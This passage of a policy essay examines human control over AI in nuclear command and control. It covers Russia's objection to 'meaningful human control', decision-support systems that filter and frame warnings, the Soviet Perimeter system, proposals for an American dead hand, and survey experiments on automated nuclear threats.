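Russia accepts human control of weapons but objects to the word "meaningful". In its reply to a December 2024 UN resolution on military AI, it called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But it did not want diplomats to discuss "meaningful human control", arguing that such categories "have no general relation to law" and politicise the talks. It had made the same objection in an earlier paper on autonomous weapons.

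The legal argument is that states can only comply with a rule if they know what it requires. Treaties and custom do not define "meaningful", so someone would have to decide whether a given state's control was good enough. Russia suspects that Western governments would make that decision. The Russian Federation (2026) complained in a paper on the related idea of "responsible" military AI that nobody has settled who would judge responsibility or "by what criteria". It expects such standards to give one group of countries complete freedom of action while holding back technology in "undesirable" countries, and it calls the REAIM summits "destructive".

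Russia would let each state choose its own forms of control, which need not be direct. It lists limits on targets, area and duration, the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off, realistic testing, trained operators, and supervision of how factories build the parts and how the military disposes of them. Much of this would fit the definitions that Article 36 and the ICRC put forward, but Russia's call for weapons to allow intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system" would not. If that system is itself automated, what is called human control could be one machine supervising another.

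The complaint about vagueness, which the United States shares, has some merit. But the law of armed conflict already relies on words that take judgement to apply. Russia accepts in its own papers that an attack must be proportionate, and it requires the official who orders the use of an AI weapon to have "adequate knowledge and skills". No treaty defines how much knowledge is adequate. In the 2026 paper, Russia also rejects "reliability" as a subjective concept and then names greater reliability as a way to maintain human control.

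Russia could reply that a state may apply such ideas at home without letting others turn them into an international test. That position is consistent, but it changes the objection from one about unclear language to one about who gets to judge. It would also explain why Russia can make a nuclear pledge while opposing the phrase "meaningful human control" everywhere else. These papers are about AI weapons in general, whereas the nuclear pledge appears in a national report, in words that Russia chose and that give nobody else a standard to apply.

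### The fear of making nuclear use acceptable

Some non-nuclear states think the pledge concedes too much to the nuclear ones. In 2023 the United States drafted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, voluntary guidelines that other governments could join. Kimball quotes a line from the original draft that used the 2022 wording to ask states to keep human control over the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The line was missing from the version that Washington asked other states to support later that year. Su and colleagues attribute the omission to officials from non-nuclear states, who warned in closed meetings that the principle could inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because the meetings were private, it is hard to tell how many governments shared this concern or how strongly.

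A government that believes nobody may ever use nuclear weapons has little reason to care whether a person or a machine gives the order. If it signs a rule that people must control nuclear use, it seems to accept that use under human control could be proper. A nuclear state might later defend a strike by pointing out that its president had personally weighed the evidence, as dozens of governments had agreed a president should.

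They might worry because of what else is in the 2022 working paper. The three governments reaffirm there that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also write that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should deter aggression, and that states should consider using them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence. The promise of human control appears a few lines later, as one of several responsible practices. A government that rejects nuclear deterrence could reasonably hesitate to endorse that promise when the same document supports deterrence.

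Disarmament advocates also fear that promises about safer management will replace promises to disarm. Kimball reports that at the 2026 conference the five NPT nuclear-weapon states removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. All five have been willing to affirm human control, though.

Still, a rule can govern how something is done without implying approval of it. The law of armed conflict governs how armies treat prisoners of war without endorsing the wars themselves. A declaration on AI could state that its signatories do not accept any use of nuclear weapons. That would not satisfy everyone, but it would answer the most direct form of the objection.

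Many non-nuclear states evidently think the principle is worth having. *Strategic Simplicity* notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition (a pro-disarmament group of states) and Brazil all called for action on AI in nuclear decisions in their papers for the 2026 conference. The year before, Mexico sponsored a UN resolution on the subject, which Russia and the United States opposed (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution urges the nuclear-weapon states to adopt their own policies. A non-nuclear state can vote for that without signing a joint statement on how to make nuclear decisions properly, which may be why the idea met less resistance in this form.

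### One person in the loop

A single leader can satisfy every pledge in the table. The US president already decides alone. In China, according to AI Frontiers, the "Chairman Responsibility System" gives launch authority to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone, a post that Xi holds along with the leadership of the Communist Party. Kimball told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that the world was already vulnerable to "potentially irrational behavior" by the few people with sole authority. He was arguing against adding unreliable software to that danger, but his remark also applies to the pledge, because having a human in the loop does not help if that human is drunk, furious or wrong.

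In its political argument for the pledge, AI Frontiers expects leaders to keep control of nuclear decisions because they are so confident in themselves. That confidence may stop machines from taking over those decisions, but it could also lead a president to ignore good advice.

One reply is that sole authority is a separate problem, older than AI, and that a pledge about machines should not have to solve it. This is reasonable diplomatically. Xi would hardly have signed a statement committing China to divide his powers, and Biden would probably not have signed one that limited the president's. Insisting on both reforms could easily have resulted in neither being adopted.

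The traditional argument for sole authority is speed. If a second person had to consent, finding and briefing that person would use up some of the eight minutes in Blair's timeline, and an attack that killed or isolated them could prevent retaliation. But this argument applies only when missiles are on their way. When the president raises the possibility of a launch and no attack is coming, requiring a second approval would do little harm.

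As worded, the Biden and Xi statement would let a state remove everyone who carries out the leader's order. Section 1638 protects the human actions that come after that order. As long as people have to check an order and turn keys, some of them can refuse or object, as Arkhipov did on the submarine B-59. It would take most of a squadron's crews to block an American launch, but an automated system would make even that impossible.

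India involves more people in the decision. Su and colleagues describe a Nuclear Command Authority in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies it with information. A council offers some protection against one member's temper or illness, but much less against a false alarm, because all its members would probably rely on the same warning.

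## The case that control must cover warning and advice

India's council and an American president share a weakness, because both judge a crisis from material that other people and machines have prepared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, imagines an extreme case of this dependence. Software processes the satellite and radar data, reports that an attack is under way and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. There is a human in the loop because the leader decides, but the leader has only the information the system supplied and so has no basis for doubting it.

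Four days before Biden and Xi met in Peru, the Arms Control Association warned in *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) that decision-support systems were creating new routes to nuclear escalation, and that none of the main initiatives on military AI dealt with them adequately. Three weeks after the meeting, Saltini and Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that without benchmarks and rules, pledges to keep a human in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety", a line that Su and colleagues quote. In July 2026, Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, brought together 20 specialists. Its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* reports a range of their views, not a consensus, but concludes that a person in the loop is not enough if AI determines which information that person receives, frames the options or shortens the time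 for reflection.

Su and colleagues describe the 2024 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine, in which the steps towards nuclear use include receiving data on missile launches and judging how critical a conventional threat is. If software supplies those findings, it helps determine whether Russia's conditions for nuclear use are met, even though the president could still take the final decision.

### From raw signal to briefing

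Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each feeds the next. Much of what AI might do in that cycle is still hypothetical, but the Federation of American Scientists reports in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

The cycle starts with filtering. A satellite that looks for missile plumes also picks up other heat and light. Software that removes the harmless signals spares analysts many useless alerts, but they can then question only the signals that reach their screens. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points out that image-recognition systems sometimes make mistakes that no person would. An analyst might spot such a mistake at once in the original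 image, but could not do so from a symbol labelled "missile" alone.

Next, software could fuse the satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture. But dual phenomenology only works if someone notices when two sensors disagree, and a combined confidence score of, say, 85 per cent could hide that the satellite indicated an attack while the radar showed nothing.

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that integrated all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the exercise for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything a real attack would produce, so someone has to look outside the data to see the mistake. That reasoning holds only if the software read nothing but the tape. Lewis and colleagues report that the actual radars showed no missiles, so software with its own connection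 to them would have had data contradicting the tape. The important safeguard is therefore a source whose data has not passed through the same computer.

Estimating what an adversary intends is harder. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish descriptive systems, which organise data, from predictive ones, which forecast events, and prescriptive ones, which recommend actions. They expect prediction to work well where physical laws apply, as with a missile's point of impact, and badly where it means inferring thoughts from actions. On a screen, though, both kinds of forecast can appear as similar numbers, such as "impact in 14 minutes" and "70 per cent likely to escalate". A leader who treats them as equally reliable is in effect letting the software judge what the adversary intends.

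Software that ranks possible responses applies somebody's idea of a good outcome. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) fears that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions. A leader can reject every option on such a menu without learning what its designers valued.

The last step is the briefing. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that its layout, formatting and wording could shape a leader's strategic choices even if the AI recommends nothing. "Five missiles inbound" and "one satellite reports five launches, no radar confirmation yet" could describe the same data. The Arms Control Association similarly warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI throughout the system may create false confidence in the information that leaders rely on.

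Mistakes can also build on each other. A false track may raise the estimate of hostile intent, which may move a large strike up the list of options. The leader then sees an alarm, a forecast and a recommendation that all agree, and may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence even though they all rest on the same false track.

Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that decision-support systems raise the risk of escalation more by "undermining the conditions needed to exercise human input" than by removing people.

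### Extended meaningful human control

Amoroso and colleagues, three Italian scholars, try to define those conditions. They adapt the ICRC's requirements for autonomous weapons. A decision-support system fires nothing, so the main danger is that it distorts what people believe about the situation. "Extended" meaningful human control therefore requires people to be in a position to do four things:

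- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true;
- form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter the system's information and advice.

In practice this takes time, mental capacity and a system that people can understand. Amoroso and colleagues think AI in nuclear warning threatens all three.

Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that good average performance is little guide to whether any one alarm is real. Suppose the sensors register 10,000 harmless events a year and the software mistakes one of them for an attack. It would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still cause a false alarm every year. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so officers would have to check each one, which could use up the time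 that the software had saved. Officers already check the alarms they get today, so only the additional checking would offset the saving. If the software reported a launch two minutes sooner and the extra checks took three, the president would have a minute less. The argument is sound, but Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how much time the software would save or how much the extra checks would take.

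Mental capacity matters because people under pressure tend to rely on the information in front of them. Amoroso and colleagues cite what Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of building the best story one can from the available information and neglecting what is missing. They also cite anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. Blame adds to the pressure, because an officer who wrongly overrides the system will be blamed personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine.

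Amoroso and colleagues take their main example from Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported that Israeli software had increased the number of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. According to one of their anonymous sources, superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was male. If these accounts are accurate, staff could reject targets but had neither the time nor the encouragement to do so. The comparison with nuclear warning is imperfect, because commanders created the time pressure in Gaza, whereas in a missile attack it comes mostly from the missile's flight time. Experiments on how readily people accept a machine's advice, covered in a later section, give more direct evidence.

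The third condition is transparency. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, writes that techniques exist to make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but that they currently reduce performance somewhat. A military might have to choose between a more accurate warning system and one that its officers can question. Transparency would not be enough by itself. Chernavskikh and Palayer observe that people who fully understand a system's logic may still be unable to check its output if the data are complex or time is short.

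Legally, states may use force in self-defence only if it is necessary and proportionate, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about an attack can excuse a response. A government that fired on a false alarm would at least need to show that it genuinely believed the alarm, which is difficult if nobody examined the grounds for believing it.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend clear responsibilities all along the chain of command and training that makes operators sceptical of the system as well as familiar with its procedures. They also want interfaces that flag likely overreliance and slow people down before high-stakes judgements. Slowing people down suits a crisis that builds over several days, but in Blair's timeline a deliberate pause would use up some of the eight minutes available.

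### Three options on the screen

Suppose satellites detect an apparent missile attack, and the warning software rates it 90 per cent likely to be real. A second program scores four possible responses from 0 to 100 by how well each would turn out if the attack were real, and the screen shows the top three. Waiting for radar confirmation scores lowest because it risks losing the missiles in their silos, so it does not appear. The leader sees only three options, all of them strikes, and chooses the one with the highest score.

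The program leaves out the one-in-ten chance that there is no attack. Its designers could include that chance by assigning a score of 100 to waiting if the alarm is false. They would also have to decide how bad a mistaken launch would be. The table shows the results for two possible scores for a mistaken launch. All the scores are invented.

| Response | Score if the attack is certain | 90% confidence, mistaken launch scores 0 | 90% confidence, mistaken launch scores −1,000 |
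|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 82 | 74 | −26 |
| Strike B | 74 | 67 | −33 |
| Strike C | 61 | 55 | −45 |
| Wait for radar | 35 | 42 | 42 |

Waiting comes last in the first two columns of scores and disappears from the screen, but it comes first by a wide margin in the third. The evidence is the same in both 90 per cent columns. The ranking changes because of a number that somebody chose, perhaps years earlier, for how bad it would be to start a nuclear war by accident.

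The screen gives no reasons for waiting, though an American president can still decline to choose. It does not show how many submarines would survive, or that the radars might confirm or contradict the warning within five minutes. The leader would have to think of waiting unprompted and argue for it against three polished alternatives. If people judge only by the information in front of them, many would not do that.

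This decision would comply with the Biden and Xi statement, because a person made it. It is less clear whether it would meet the standard of extended meaningful human control, because the four conditions concern what the system detects and recommends, not the options it leaves out. A conscientious leader might check everything on the screen and still not discover that waiting was the best choice. Pugwash's requirements deal with this better, because they include access to independent assessments. An adviser who had not worked from the system's list of options might well suggest waiting. A simpler remedy would be to require the system always to show waiting as an option, along with its likely consequences.

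### The comparison with human staff

Presidents have never worked from raw infrared data. Warning teams, planners and the STRATCOM commander already select what reaches the president, so if control means knowing everything that others left out, no leader has ever had it. A human planner could also omit the option of waiting. Automation is not new here either, and Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that automation bias has long affected armed forces.

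But armed forces already control the people who filter information. Lin describes the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties, including those who work on command and control. They can lose their certification over debts, drug misuse, emotional disorders or security violations. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research group, has examined a STRATCOM instruction on missile warning that sets out how to avoid and manage errors. Control therefore already extends to warning when people do the work, and those who want it to cover AI can be seen as asking governments to keep an existing safeguard when software takes over some of that work.

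A leader can also ask a general why an option is missing, or ask a second general. Some AI systems can answer questions too, but their opacity makes it hard to check whether the explanation matches how the system reached its result. This is a difference of degree, since Petrov could not fully explain his gut feeling either. Still, ten copies of one program will probably all make the same mistake, which is unlikely with ten officers.

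People who screen warnings can fail, as the Russian radar crew did in 1995. Amoroso and colleagues argue that people and machines have different weaknesses, so each can catch some of the other's errors. They do not claim that people are better overall.

That works only if the person's judgement is independent. Suppose software wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten, and so does an officer. If their errors are unrelated, only one false alarm in a hundred gets past both. If the officer always agrees with the software, one in ten still gets through. This is the central concern of Pugwash's report, which suggests that the greatest danger may come from a combination of human and machine weaknesses, with AI amplifying assumptions that leaders under pressure fail to question.

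### How much should the standard cover?

A rule that covered everything that informs a nuclear decision would be far too broad. Lin points out that people in nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with autocomplete, a use of AI that nobody objects to. No military will accept a standard that forbids this, but a standard that exempts whatever a military considers harmless may forbid nothing.

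In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi recommends using AI only as a decision-support tool and keeping launch commands physically separate from early-warning systems. This would help prevent a false alarm from launching missiles automatically. But Sethi treats advice as the safe use of AI, while Amoroso and colleagues think humans can lose control at that stage without noticing.

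Lin prefers to judge each use by its risk. He proposes five principles:

1. People remain the most important element in nuclear command and control. "Meaningful" human control is better than "in the loop", even without a fixed definition, because it makes governments ask what the person is there to do.
2. The risk of AI depends on the rest of a state's nuclear posture. A false warning is less dangerous to a country without silo-based missiles, which has less reason to launch quickly.
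3. States are unlikely to agree on limits to military AI, because they could not verify them.
4. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to flag people who should not have access to nuclear weapons.

For the fourth principle, Lin lists six features that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to three cases. Some entries are his own judgements, and the rest are rough extensions of them.

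| Less risky if... | Predicting when parts will fail | Choosing targets in peacetime | Ranking strike options during an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Yes | No | No |
| Civilian industry does something similar | Yes | In part | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes | In part | No |
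| The system still works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Yes | Yes, later review | Mainly the leader's refusal |

This answers the objection that a broad standard would forbid useful tools well. Maintenance software passes easily, and so would automatic word completion. Lin is less successful against the objection that the standard would be meaningless. He says the six features have no common scale and policymakers should weigh them together, so he sets no point at which a use becomes unacceptable. Two governments could therefore fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

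Saltini comes closer to setting a limit. She argues that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. She sees the most benefit in narrow tasks with human oversight and a backup system, and in training and war games, where an AI's strange errors might be useful because they present officers with unexpected situations. Her limit would rule out an image-recognition system that could raise a nuclear alarm with nothing to verify it. It might allow the same system alongside an independent radar, if its makers had also largely dealt with false detections and cyberattacks. But no test can prove that a failure will never be catastrophic, so in practice someone would have to decide how small a chance is small enough. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want states to settle such questions system by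 system.

Even a precise rule for nuclear warning and advice would not cover all of the danger. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces relied on the same satellites, its leaders might see the attack as a threat to those forces. The AI would have no connection to any nuclear command system, so the rule would not apply to it.

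## The case that automation can make nuclear forces safer

Most published work on AI and nuclear weapons is pessimistic. Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a February 2025 search using the chatbot Perplexity found several hundred works since 2022 that seemed mostly negative about AI in nuclear operations. He left out articles by the US military or about its views, where he would probably have found the most supporters. Some supporters of automation want AI to help leaders understand a possible attack sooner. Others want a machine to guarantee retaliation, so that no enemy could expect to escape it by killing the leaders first.

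### Better warning

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) argues that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. A state that detects attacks reliably is harder to surprise, so its rivals have less reason to attempt a surprise attack. The Arms Control Association notes that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also see possible benefits, such as more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces. Messmer also conditionally supports using AI in early warning.

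Depp and Scharre want machines to supply speed and precision while people judge the context. They ask whether the United States should adopt a "dual algorithm" rule, modelled on dual phenomenology, under which two AI systems trained on different data would have to agree. The rule would protect better against a flaw in one program than against a faulty satellite that supplies data to both. They also suggest that when software detects a missile being fuelled, it should report "fueling", not "preparing to launch", because only "fueling" describes what it detected.

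Most of these benefits have yet to be realized. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, though work continues on protecting NC3 from cyberattack. That protection may be the easiest use to justify, since it could make warnings more trustworthy without advising anyone to launch.

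### Where three minutes would go

Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on where in the process it saves time. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the missiles at minute 1 and warning teams report their assessment at minute 4. If software made that assessment instantly, the president would join the call at minute 6 instead of minute 9 and would have eleven minutes to choose instead of eight.

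But the ground radars still could not detect the missiles before minute 10, because the missiles have to come into their view. If the radars confirm the attack at minute 15, the president still has only two minutes with both kinds of evidence. All three extra minutes come while the satellites are the only source of evidence. The table compares this with saving the same three minutes elsewhere.

| Where software saves three minutes | President's total time | Time after radar confirmation |
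|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| First satellite assessment | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Radar confirmation | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Sending and carrying out the order | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |

A president could use the early minutes to reach advisers or telephone Moscow, but a frightened president would also have longer to order a launch before the radar results arrive. Faster radar analysis would be more useful, but only if the radars had collected enough data by minute 12. Faster execution saves the most time, but it might mean removing people who check the order.

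Faster weapons can cancel these gains. Blair allows ten minutes between the end of the president's deliberation and the first Russian detonations. If missiles arrived three minutes sooner, the president would have to decide three minutes sooner, and the eleven minutes for deliberation would shrink back to eight. If a submarine-launched missile arrived after 15 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 5 but, even with the faster satellite assessment, would not join the call until a minute after that.

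Faster procedures on the other side could also offset the time saved. Suppose American and Russian software each save three minutes, and Russian commanders use theirs to launch sooner instead of thinking for longer. An American president trying to explain an accidental launch to Moscow would have three minutes less to do it, and the time saved by the American software would only make up for that loss. The extra checks that Amoroso and colleagues expect could use up the saved time as well.

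A state can gain far more time if it is able to retaliate after an attack instead of having to act on a warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed this had little reason to act on a satellite warning alone. Blair (2014), however, writes that Moscow followed Washington in adopting launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system allowed this and that Russia's current doctrine mentions it, but doubts that it was ever the main plan.

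Waiting does leave a problem. Surviving missiles are useless if everyone with the authority to launch them is dead.

### Perimeter

The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s. In the West it is better known as the Dead Hand. Podvig describes how it fitted into the wider command system:

1. An alarm reaches the General Staff, and a duty officer calls the political and military leaders into a secure conference.
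2. The leaders can send a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it enables the system to carry a launch order, which is physically impossible in peacetime.
3. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the leaders are alive, they can order a launch or choose not to.
4. If there have been nuclear explosions and both the leaders and the General Staff's main command post are gone, a reserve command post can issue the order.
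5. Special missiles take off and radio the order directly to the silos.

The Soviet Union tested this last step on 13 November 1984, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a larger missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched itself towards Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East.

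Accounts differ on what people would do at the reserve post. Blair, who interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, wrote that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, drawing on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, reports that Soviet leaders considered full automation but chose a version in which junior officers deep underground would decide.

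A 1985 Soviet document supports Hoffman's version. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), the document shows the Communist Party official Oleg Belyakov complaining that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. He would hardly have complained if the country already had one. Podvig concludes that the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode, but he does not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

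Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Russian Defense Policy's blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a 2018 report in which Viktor Yesin, a former missile forces general, said the system was working and had even been improved. The same blog summarises a retired colonel's claim that Russia took it off duty in 1995.

If an officer does decide, there is a human in the loop, but most definitions of meaningful human control would require more. The officer would know that nuclear weapons had exploded and would have heard nothing from Moscow, but might not know who had attacked or whether the war was already over. Perimeter could also launch the missiles without giving people further down the chain of command a chance to object. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault caused about thirty Soviet missile command centres to receive an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig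 reports that staff at all but one recognised the mistake and did not comply.

Still, Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Depp and Scharre explain that it was meant to spare leaders from having to decide in a hurry. A Soviet leader who trusted it could ignore a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the alarm turned out to be real. And because several conditions had to be met before the system could act, a false satellite warning like the one in 1983 could not have triggered it. This is a better safety argument than the one for faster assessment, because a reason to wait helps a leader more than three extra minutes.

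The danger is that explosions and a loss of communications could have a cause other than an attack. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have held back after a single nuclear explosion because they thought it was an accident, but a fully automatic system might have retaliated anyway.

The United States dealt with the same problem by relying on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Soviet leaders disliked delegating that power to generals, so their machinery reflected distrust of officers as much as trust in computers.

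### An American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), make a more radical proposal in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that new weapons are leaving the president too little time to respond. They quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might give six minutes' warning. Stealthy cruise missiles might give less, because radar may not detect them.

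Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives to automation and see serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles by road and rail. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its rivals to try to frighten them into arms control.

Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for various kinds of attack, and direct the launch. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI is "no panacea" and that their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, not this particular solution. In March 2024, War on the Rocks, the online magazine that carried the article, published their renewed call, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

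The problem is real, but a missile that arrives in six minutes mainly threatens leaders. At Mach 5 it would travel roughly 550 kilometres in that time, enough to reach Washington from a ship offshore but not the missile silos in the interior. Submarines at sea would survive too. The United States would need someone alive with the authority to give the order. Backup command posts or advance delegation to officers could provide that without letting software choose the response.

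The proposal is also riskier than Perimeter in one important way, because Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, so a false satellite alarm is not enough to trigger a launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) replied that it was at least uncertain whether an AI would have made the same decision as Petrov.

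A simple calculation shows how reliable such a system would have to be. Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, and that automated retaliation would halve it. The system would prevent one attack in every hundred such crises, so if its chance of launching by mistake in each crisis were more than 1 per cent, it would start more nuclear wars than it prevented. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch by their command system to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but it is much harder to show that a system meets such a target than to set one.

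Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out dead hand systems explicitly and strengthen its retaliatory forces instead. They point to a law from the 1980s that required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. Lowther and McGiffin would object that stronger forces are expensive and that the country might still have to absorb a first strike, with terrible casualties. That objection is fair, but automated retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either, so it would prevent those deaths only if it deterred the attack.

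### Do automated threats work better?

Automation could also make threats more believable. Political scientists often compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, because the computer would carry out the threat even though doing so would be suicidal.

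Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO if it used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's response. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one.

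| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
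| Fear of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. The second experiment no longer stated that a computer would make the final decision, which left open the possibility that a person could override it. The automated threat still seemed more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer clear.

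The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they were more willing to back down when the threat was automated even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The politicians saw both versions of the threat, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this design.

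*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest". It does not recommend that anyone automate nuclear launches, and it specifically warns NATO countries against doing so. It recommends that governments threaten sanctions against states that build such systems, strengthen their own retaliatory forces, rehearse responses to automated threats and negotiate a binding ban, even though compliance with it might be impossible to verify.

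The experiments give little support to the claim that automation makes nuclear forces safer, because the state that benefited was an invader using nuclear threats to keep what it had seized. The experiments also do not show that an American dead hand would deter a nuclear attack on the United States, a question Schwartz and Horowitz leave to future research. Most people already find it believable that a country would retaliate after such an attack, so automation can add less credibility to the threat.

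### Credibility and the power to stop

Participants in the experiments did not have to wonder whether the automated system existed, but a real government would. Schwartz and Horowitz note that no state is likely to share the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses, and that states would be tempted to bluff. They suggest that a public test could help. But when the Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984, American intelligence tracked both missiles and, according to Blair, the test seemed unremarkable. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, later called the Soviet Union's decision to keep it secret "utter stupidity" because a system that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Belyakov's 1985 document had proposed notifying the adversary.

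An adversary who doubts the automation might act as if the threat were a bluff, and if the system were real, NATO aircraft could trigger a launch that neither side wanted. Keeping an override to cancel the launch would reduce that danger but weaken the threat, because an adversary who knew about it could hope the leader would use it. With no override, the threat might be more convincing, but nobody could stop a launch caused by a faulty sensor or a hacker. A leader could claim the system had no override and secretly keep one. That would be safer than a system nobody could stop, but a rival who believed the claim might put its own forces on higher alert.

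Nuclear-armed drones raise a similar problem. A crew launches a missile after the decision to strike has been made, but a drone could patrol for days before anyone decided whether to use its weapon. Depp and Scharre want the United States to promise not to put nuclear weapons on drones that are meant to return, because control would depend on a radio link. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

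Leaders may still want automation when they fear losing all control of their nuclear forces. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider in which players faced a possible collapse of their nuclear command system. Some gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, players wanted algorithms to decide whether to retaliate, though they rarely explained how this would work. The games were short and stressful by design, so they are weak evidence of what a government would build in peacetime. But they suggest that a promise to keep people in control would be hardest to honour when leaders expected to lose contact with their forces.

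## Do people catch the machine's errors?

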